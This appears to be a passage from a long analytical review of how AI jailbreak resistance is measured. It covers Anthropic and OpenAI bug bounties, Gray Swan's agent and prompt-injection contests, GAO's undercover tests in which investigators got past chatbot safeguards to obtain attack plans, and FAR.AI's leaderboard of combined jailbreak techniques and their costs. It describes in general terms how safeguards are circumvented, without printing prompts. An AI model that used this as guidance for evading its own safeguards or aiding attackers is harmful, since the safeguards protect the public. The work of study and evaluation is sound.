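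Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers practice questions with their grading criteria, and paid more for attacks that covered more questions. These changes probably made the testers more effective. But Anthropic also stopped counting requests against a credit allowance, which may have encouraged testers to send more requests for each break they found. That would lower the measured rate even if the safeguards stayed the same.

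A break can also be less useful to an attacker than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues applied two known attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it took a test of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way gets a much less capable assistant, though the gap between the two scores suggests that people could find attacks that reduce its capability less.

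### Attacks by the customer and attacks on the customer

Between March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger contest, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI companies. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases and shopping sites. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers hid the models' names and wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk, and the participant had to obtain another patient's records. An AI system judged each attempt, and government experts were available to hear appeals.

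Participants made every model break its rules on every task. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides successes by sessions, and a session can contain several attempts.

That overall figure combines two kinds of adversary. In a direct attack, the adversary is the customer talking to the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, the adversary hides instructions in a web page, log file or other material that the agent reads while working for a customer, who is then the victim. Checking the customer's identity or closing their account would not stop the attacker in that case.

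| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a harmful goal | 7.0% | not tested |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| **All** | **5.7%** | **27.1%** |

The relevant average for deliberate adversarial users is therefore 5.7%. It can't be compared with Anthropic's results, because many of the agents were enforcing a business's own rules, such as a legal limit on the price of insulin, rather than a ban on weapons information. It also covers all participants, including those who were still learning.

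Reusing a successful attack takes far less skill than finding one. The organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of tasks with one attack per task, and most did so on nearly all tasks with ten. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on others.

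Gray Swan's more recent contests have focused on indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants tried to manipulate agents without the user noticing. They made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%. In October 2026 the company relaunched its contest website, the Arena, with its largest competition so far, a $300,000 contest on the same subject funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). This competition mostly tests how well agents protect their users, and provides little evidence about customers who are themselves the attackers.

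On the relaunched Arena's public site, anyone can attack models that have their usual safeguards. In its private arenas, vetted participants who have signed non-disclosure agreements sometimes work on models without safeguards. The rules require a human participant to operate each AI agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. The new site offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more people.

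### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology, all restricted to people it has invited or approved.

| Bounty | Product | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 onwards | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | not stated | $50,000 |

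To win the first bounty, a tester had to get the model to answer every question with one jailbreaking prompt, starting from an empty chat (OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025)). OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The second round also required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation (OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025)). This brings the test closer to real use, where a flag can lead to a ban, but the condition as worded doesn't cover the failed attempts that came before the winning prompt.

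OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) has no separate prize for using several prompts, only discretionary awards for partial wins. A real adversary would have no reason to use the same prompt for every question. A tester who used a different jailbreak for each of five questions would have shown that the product gives dangerous help, but would not qualify for the main reward.

These terms make everything the testers write, receive and discover confidential. In July 2026 the company turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). OpenAI did not mention in that announcement or in the April terms whether anyone had won an earlier round. Secrecy keeps jailbreaks that work away from people who would misuse them, but it also lets a company choose which results to publish. Anthropic's disclosures suggest a reasonable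 middle course, since the company reported the number of breaks and the hours of work behind them without releasing the attacks. The organisers of He and Zharmagambetov's contest took another, publishing only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on a closed model, and giving the full set to the British and American government institutes.

### "Nobody won" and "nobody could"

A bounty can end without a winner even when the safeguard can be broken. In the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, no participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

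If nobody in a random sample of *n* people succeeds, the share of the whole population who could is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 183 active testers in Anthropic's first bounty, none of whom succeeded, that limit is about 1.6%, or 160 people in every 10,000. In the public challenge, one of 339 participants (about 0.3%) found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with that limit, although the questions differed.

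People who enter a bounty are an unrepresentative sample of attackers. Anthropic selected for skill, which should have made its testers better than most malicious users. It also selected for ethics, and a confidentiality agreement may put off academics who want to publish. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $19 per estimated hour of work, excluding almost $3,000 in survey fees. The public challenge paid about $15, and most participants received nothing. Many skilled security consultants could earn more elsewhere, so some of the people best able to break the safeguards may never have tried.

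People who find a good attack may prefer to keep it. Once they report it, the company can fix the weakness, and they lose a method that might have worked on the next model or won the next contest. A prize that goes only to the first winner also gives later finders nothing for reporting. When OpenAI doubled its reward in July 2026, the increase also applied to GPT-5.5, so anyone who had withheld a jailbreak since April could now hope for $50,000 instead of $25,000. Waiting is risky, because somebody else may claim the prize or the company may fix the flaw. None of these programmes can measure how often people withhold attacks despite that risk.

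Bounty hunters also tend to stop once they have earned their money. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers were paid for answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and might have found more powerful attacks with a better incentive. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each further answer that reached three-quarters of the unprotected model's detail. Payment by results can also encourage the wrong behavior, as when the first bounty's testers learned to satisfy the grader.

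Contests make a product look weaker than it is when they let participants keep attacking it without banning them. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge held nearly 900 chats each on average, and those in the 2025 agent contest made about 900 attempts each. An ordinary customer who kept asking about chemical weapons would risk being banned long before reaching that number.

The choice of questions can also decide the result. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. With ten easier questions, somebody might have won. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. They also use their best tester's result to illustrate why partial success may not be enough. If each step of a weapons project requires a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each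 one, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't try again or look up the missing answer elsewhere, so the real protection is probably much weaker.

Companies that want to find weaknesses before a launch tend to give selected testers much more help than bounty participants get. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations test the safeguards for more than a month. Like UK AISI, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. OpenAI fixed everything they found before the launch, but it still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

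### How the brief shapes the findings

The wording of the instructions can change the outcome, even with the same testers and product. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in 13 respects, including length, subject and whether they defined harm. Some asked testers to make the AI behave badly in any way they liked, while others named one narrow risk and listed its subcategories.

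The researchers then ran a simulation with an AI model as the tester. They took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic, Gray Swan and UK AISI, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, for example, the broadest version named only the general category, the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest added one particular poison. The AI tester wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open-weight models, with everything else held constant.

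| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or narrow description of the risk | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of a narrower description depended on the kind of harm. Attacks aimed at physical harm became less successful as the description became narrower, perhaps because naming a poison made the target models more likely to refuse. Attacks aimed at psychological harm worked best with the narrowest description. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). A company could therefore make a product look safer by testing it for a different kind of harm.

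The findings on examples and definitions are less certain. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the subject and level of detail, but whether a brief contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five original briefs it came from, and those differ in many other ways. A definition of harm may also make an AI tester more reluctant to write attacks, which would not happen with a motivated human. The patterns held when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target, but Feffer and colleagues have not yet repeated the study with people.

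At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that giving human testers practice questions and grading criteria improved the quality of submissions, which fits the simulated result for examples. But Anthropic changed the rewards at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the instructions contributed. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results or, where the text is too sensitive, describing its main features. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a low success rate reflects strong safeguards or instructions that misdirected the testers.

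## The US Government Accountability Office's undercover tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It gave the companies no warning, unlike in a bounty or prize contest, where the company knows that people are attacking its product and usually lets them continue. GAO's investigators posed as ordinary customers and asked for help planning an attack. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them, and in less than 12 hours each platform produced a plan that GAO judged feasible.

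Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to describe how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18. GAO had already concluded in December 2025, in *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. The new tests give some idea of how much work misuse takes for someone with an ordinary account.

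### Two scenarios and four platforms

After consulting experts, GAO chose one scenario that threatened national security and one that threatened the economy. In the first, the investigators asked for help with an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties. In the second, they asked for help with attacking the electrical grid.

Both scenarios fall outside the subjects that receive the most testing. The US government's pre-release testing agreements with the major AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. It found no apparent plans to systematically measure how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Companies have also concentrated their extra safeguards on biology. GAO was therefore probably testing some of the weaker safeguards in these products,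 and its results are poor evidence of how well the biology classifiers work.

GAO selected the four platforms that Americans used most in April 2026 and labelled them A to D. It randomly assigned two to each scenario, which kept investigators from giving a platform the scenario they expected it to handle badly. GAO published a redacted summary of each test but withheld the prompts, the bypass techniques and the platforms' names. It shared its findings with the companies on request, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

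### From refusal to plan

The investigators used individual accounts under invented identities and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, as the consultant Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. They started on free accounts and later bought subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, which allowed heavier use. They planned to end a test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it produced none.

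The investigators first tried prewritten prompts from academic studies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the research organisation MITRE, but these failed on every platform. They then improvised, adapting their messages to each platform's answers and using what GAO calls common techniques for bypassing safeguards, and this worked on every platform. A tester who used only the prewritten prompts would have reported that the safeguards held on all four products.

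The tests took less than 12 hours, or a day and a half of office work, per platform. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, described one company's analysis of more than 300 prompts from the investigators. If the investigators sent them all within 12 hours, they averaged at least one every two and a half minutes, a pace a person can manage by typing.

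That company told GAO that about a third of the exchanges were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third were redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but the investigators still got what they wanted. OpenAI, which may be the company he meant, reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa.

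Even with such a low rate, the investigators could have obtained a feasible plan if the three bad answers contained the dangerous part. In that case, better refusal training or a better classifier might have prevented it. But the investigators may also have assembled much of the plan from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable individually, and then only a check on the whole conversation would have helped. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the transcripts.

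### Suspension after the fact

GAO includes account suspension among the safeguards its prompts triggered, but according to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not determine whether safeguards or errors were responsible. The tests therefore don't show whether a customer who lost an account halfway through could open another and finish.

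The tests suggest that the companies were slow to suspend users. About 100 of the prompts in Walsh's example ended in refusals, and the investigators apparently didn't lose their account while they were still working. If each refusal had carried an independent 5% chance of immediate suspension, a customer would have kept their account through 100 refusals less than 1% of the time. The real chance of suspension per refusal was probably below 3%.

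Slow enforcement does little to stop someone who can obtain a plan in a day or two. GAO's tests may have slightly exaggerated this problem because the investigators stopped at the first potentially feasible plan, so any review that took longer could not have interrupted them.

### How GAO checked the plans

GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan made with it. The investigators agreed with experts on which parts they could check safely. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a continuity-of-operations director at an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They did not build a device, and Brinsa notes that GAO admits it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

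The visits revealed that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked an obstacle at the site, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). An attacker who visited the site would notice such errors and could work around them. Errors in technical instructions are harder for a novice to spot, and a novice has no expert, such as a bomb squad commander, to check them.

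The checks are good evidence that the essential information was correct, but weaker evidence that the inexperienced person the investigators posed as could have recognised it as correct and used it. FedScoop quotes GAO's conclusion that malicious actors who carried out the plans could have caused "grave harm" to the country. That may well be true, but only if the attackers were competent enough to carry out the plans and nobody stopped them.

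### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it works to improve safety with each release. Mascaro reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. But the company said it could not verify GAO's findings, and it objected to the comparison between models.

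Anthropic also told GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. The principle is sound, but the investigators faced every layer that applied to an ordinary account and still got a plan on every platform. The layers would have needed to work faster or share more information about the conversation to make a difference.

Nobody can judge the claimed improvements from the companies' replies alone. Brinsa rightly notes that promising improvements is not the same as rerunning the tests. The companies could use GAO's findings, which it shares with them on request, to test their current products and publish the results without revealing the prompts. Repeating the old messages would not be enough. GAO's investigators succeeded by adapting to the chatbots' answers, so the new testers would need to be free to do the same.

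### What secrecy adds to a test

GAO's investigators faced the same usage limits, monitoring and risk of suspension as any other customer. The companies could not prepare for the test or treat the testers' accounts differently. Anthropic's public challenge and OpenAI's exercise for UK AISI, by contrast, left out some of the enforcement.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to explain. The investigators saw that messages had been deleted but had no logs to show why. They also couldn't tell whether a monitoring system had missed their conversations, which would call for better detection, or had flagged them for an employee who hadn't yet looked, which would call for a quicker response. A covert test followed by a joint review of the logs would keep most of the realism and let investigators answer such questions.

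The government investigators also differed from real plotters in having no reason to fear arrest. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to a related item in Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The risk of being reported may make some plotters give up sooner, but others would be more persistent than GAO, which was prepared to stop after 24 working hours.

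A skilled user can have an account that looks like a beginner's. The investigators knew enough to take prompts from published research and to change their approach when those prompts failed. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so 12 hours is not an estimate for the general public.

### Persistence after a refusal

The tests are most informative about customers who keep going after a refusal. All four attempts succeeded. That is a small sample, but if each attempt had an independent chance of success below 47%, the investigators would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding every time. So in spring 2026, someone with similar skill and a couple of days probably had at least roughly even odds of getting a plan from one of these products.

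After a refusal, the customer could still send another message. Companies have some reason to allow this, because a novelist or an engineer at a power company who is refused may explain what the information is for and deserve an answer. Closing the conversation after every refusal would punish many people like them.

A product could instead become stricter with each refusal on the same dangerous subject and eventually end the conversation. Walsh told FedScoop that this technology can't currently work out the motive behind a question, but counting refusals doesn't require knowing the motive. OpenAI announced a similar measure on October 30. Bot Mutiny reports that the company plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which users fixate on violence and to limit what it says about violence and weapons. How much this helps against a deliberate adversarial user will depend on whether the restriction carries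 over to new chats. If it doesn't, ending the conversation may delay the user by only a few minutes.

### No ranking and no measure of uplift

GAO's results can't show which company has the best safeguards, even to someone who knows which platform each letter stands for. If testers could get a plan from one platform in 90% of attempts and from another in 30%, a single test of each would still produce plans from both 27% of the time. The platforms also faced different scenarios, so a difference between A and C could come from the subject as easily as from the safeguards. GAO acknowledges that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-run comparison of news coverage. Ranking the platforms would require repeated attempts at the same tasks and a measure of effort, such as the dollar cost FAR.AI uses.

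The evidence on uplift is also thin. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans hearings on AI risks, said that the threat to public safety "is no longer theoretical". The tests support her claim insofar as the chatbots supplied information they were supposed to withhold. How much the chatbots increased the danger depends on what the same person could have done without them.

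GAO acknowledges on its summary page that the information was not new, but says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO timed only the chatbots and had no comparison group planning the same attacks with a search engine, so the experiment did not measure the "weeks or months". UK AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols did include people who had only the internet, so it could quantify the models' contribution.

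A similar study of GAO's scenarios would give some novices a chatbot and others a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Because so much of the material is already public, the search-engine group might produce equally good plans but take longer. The chatbot could still add to the danger, because some people would abandon a project that took months, and a longer project gives friends, shopkeepers and the police more time to notice it.

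## FAR.AI's comparison of what it costs to break four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, so it could compare the companies, which GAO's design did not allow. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also estimates how much an attacker would pay in API fees to find a universal jailbreak.

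### Combining public techniques

Most jailbreaks combine several techniques. FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mainly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. It rewrote them in a general form because companies tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. Twenty-three carry the forbidden request and can work as attacks on their own. The other 44 support them, for example by disguising text or following up on the model's first answer. Together they allow more than 100 million valid combinations.

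A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 core techniques. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 with the same even spread, choosing supporting techniques that usually work. The red-teamer didn't tailor any of these 500 to a particular model or subject.

FAR.AI sent the attacks through the companies' APIs as ordinary messages, some with a fixed follow-up. The results therefore cover the models' refusals and the API's filters, but not the chat apps. The cost estimates include only API fees, not staff time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. This omission is large because FAR.AI sent each model 60,000 forbidden requests in the first round alone, and a company would probably notice a customer who did the same.

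### The requests and the three rounds

The test set contains 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half make the harmful purpose plain. The other half ask for technical details with little legitimate use and give no reason, as a careful attacker would. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to help write the requests, and two outside experts reviewed each technical request. The experts disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where ordinary industry also uses knowledge that is useful for weapons.

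Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI eliminated weak attacks in three rounds, separately for each model and domain.

| Round | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 |

An attack that passed the last round, with a success rate of at least 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain. In an interview summarised in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained that the focus was on single domains because different people pose different threats. People who write ransomware, for example, don't usually build bombs.

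### Grading the answers

Some models now respond to dangerous requests with safe, related information. A model asked how to build explosives, for example, might list licensed pyrotechnicians. A grader that looked only for a refusal would count this as a successful attack. FAR.AI therefore had a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, check whether each answer complied with the request, whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a list prepared for that request.

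Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. The automatic grader agreed with them on 89%. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. FAR.AI calculated all three figures after relabelling the 84 answers on which the people and the grader had disagreed. The second reviewers did not know either verdict, but rechecking only the disagreements can only increase agreement. The error rates before relabelling, 2.9% and 28.5%, were not much worse.

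Most of the grader's errors make the models look safer than they are. If the grader missed 23.6% of a jailbreak's successes, the jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The grader probably misses a smaller share of successes for strong jailbreaks, which tend to produce clearer answers, but the published counts are still more likely to be too low than too high.

### What the two searches found

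The table counts each attack once, even if it was universal in several domains.

| Model | Random search (1,000 attacks) | Expert-guided (500 attacks) | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's set was half the size, so comparing totals understates how much experience helped. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Someone with the red-teamer's experience could expect to break either model within two or three tries. On these two models, the expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

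*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The technical report supports a narrower claim, that $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and random search found none for Gemini in biology either.

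The grader may account for part of the biology result. It missed a third of the successful attacks there, more than in any other domain. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. But the grader recognised ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so its errors can't have hidden every jailbreak that worked. The companies' filters also appear to provide real protection. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Google's API blocked at least 97% of them before the model answered, and SpaceXAI's blocked more than 80%. Neither blocked any of the explosives requests this way. Grok 4.5 improved on its predecessor in biology but did no better in the other four domains.

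Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got the same score but relied on different layers of safeguards. Anthropic's API blocked every undisguised request in all five domains. OpenAI's blocked most of those about biology and hacking but at most a fifth of the others, leaving the model to refuse the rest. The leaderboard doesn't measure the false positives that such a broad filter as Anthropic's causes. Gleave says Fable 5 treated even his question about how sake is fermented as a biology request.

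### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the results together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with defences that competitors have already described and deployed, such as filters on requests and answers, probes, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Gleave would choose the reasoning monitors if he could have only one defence, because a jailbroken model usually still writes out the harmful plan in its reasoning.

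Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. A company whose model fails has left out protection that others have shown to be practical, whereas one whose model passes may only have trained it on this family of attacks, which is easy because a program can generate millions of examples. FAR.AI intends to revise the list regularly, and will have to, or the standard will gradually come to measure only whether companies have prepared for it.

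The four companies received an unredacted report before publication. Their response may depend on how seriously they take such findings. Gleave says one developer dismissed a severe universal jailbreak as "not on our roadmap", while another treated a similar one as a top priority.

### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be small variations on the same idea. An appendix to the report therefore estimates the cost of finding a first reliable jailbreak. The imagined attacker tries candidates in random order, tests each on a few requests, and runs a full test only on the promising ones:

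cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × (*V* ÷ *W*) × *R*

- *c* is the average price of one attempt.
- *K*₁ is the number of requests in the quick test, set at 8.
- *s* is the average chance that a candidate passes the quick test.
- *K* is the number of requests in the full test. FAR.AI uses 103, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.
- *V* is the number of candidates.
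- *W* is the number of candidates expected to pass both tests.
- *R* is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose each attempt costs five cents, a tenth of 1,000 candidates pass the quick test, 20 would pass both tests, and the correction is 1.5. On average, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5, attempts per candidate and tries 50 candidates. The cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $66. Running the full test on every candidate would raise the cost to about $386.

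To calculate *R*, FAR.AI compares the techniques in each pair of candidates, leaving out any that all candidates share. The overlap is the number of techniques the two have in common divided by the number of distinct techniques they use in total. Ten equally promising jailbreaks with nothing in common give an *R* of 1, while ten identical ones give an *R* of 10 and an estimated cost ten times higher.

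This correction is hard to justify as part of a price. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, someone drawing at random needs about 90 draws to find one, whether or not the ten are similar. Similarity matters much more for repair, because one fix might stop ten near-duplicates, while ten unrelated jailbreaks might need ten fixes.

With the formula, the estimates for the two weaker models are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
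|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings and found that the order of the models never changed. The order of the domains is less stable. Hacking is Grok's weakest domain by simple averages, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search found any jailbreaks. A company deciding which domain to repair first would reach opposite conclusions about hacking depending on the method it used.

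FAR.AI lists the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "over $14,200" each in all five domains. When FAR.AI finds no jailbreak, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so it replaces *W* with 3, the largest expected number of successes reasonably compatible with finding none. The result is a lower limit on the average cost, and an individual attacker could spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of success within the first $1,500.

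The 12 model-domain combinations without a jailbreak all have the same limit, even though the models' prices differ. The limit also stays at $14,200 for an attacker who skips the quick test, although skipping it should make the search much more expensive. The limit is therefore best treated as a rough order of magnitude, and it gives no reason to prefer either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol over the other.

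FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold difference in cost compares $58, a simple average, with $14,200, a limit from the formula. The gap is still very large if both figures come from the formula. The two stronger models then cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini.

### What zero successes in 1,000 trials allows

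With no successes in 1,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such combinations work. This limit comes from the 3/*n* rule used above for Anthropic's bounty testers, or more exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). FAR.AI's two-sided interval puts the limit at nearly 0.4%. In a space of more than 100 million combinations, 0.3% would still be over 300,000 jailbreaks.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but they are only partly so. Each core technique appears in about 43 of the random combinations, and if a model detects the technique, all 43 may fail together. If the core technique alone determined the outcome, FAR.AI would have run only 23 independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 12%. The supporting techniques clearly make a difference, so the correct limit is probably between the original figure and 12%.

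The expert's 500 failures were not a random sample, so the 0.6% limit that the same formula would give is weak evidence about combinations in general. They do show that an experienced person working from this list, without seeing how the models responded, failed to break either of the stronger models. Another expert might have made better choices.

A model could also get a zero without refusing every request. An attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would fail the 75% test, but it might be enough for an attacker with one specific question.

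### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI fixed every attack in advance and left out methods that use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. Such methods need a long series of queries to the live model, and running them across so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. The exclusion is reasonable for a minimum standard, but it means the comparison doesn't test the adaptation that makes deliberate adversarial users dangerous.

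Other tests suggest that this matters a lot. GAO's investigators succeeded only when they began to improvise, and UK AISI, which had more access than FAR.AI, repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch. Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

Letting attackers adapt can also change how models compare. In *proprietary problems*, the security company Cisco tested 15 proprietary models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker kept trying. Single messages worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 at almost the same rate, 2.19% and 2.74%, but in longer conversations the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Attack success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations. Switching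 on Grok's reasoning mode was associated with a fall of about 45 points in its rate for longer conversations, so a setting can matter as much as the choice of model.

FAR.AI's ranking is therefore solid evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked protection against common attacks. It provides much less evidence about how long the two stronger models would withstand an attacker who learns from each refusal.

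### Scores that answer other questions

The July results are also becoming outdated, since Google and OpenAI have released newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes some of these, but its main measure is the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. Each attack uses one or more messages, and many of the attacks come from Gray Swan's public contests. The last two columns below show how many attempts an attacker would need for a 50% chance of at least one success, if attempts were independent.

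| Model, November 2026 | Chemical, per attempt | Biological, per attempt | Attempts for an even chance, chemical | Attempts for an even chance, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 | 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 | 24 |

These percentages can't show whether Google has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found, because they count a single success as a break, whereas FAR.AI required one attack to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. A model could have no universal jailbreak and still give a persistent user one forbidden answer after a few dozen attempts. The chance of success per attempt is the better measure of the risk from someone who needs a single fact. For someone who needs months of help, a better measure is how hard it is to find a reliable jailbreak.

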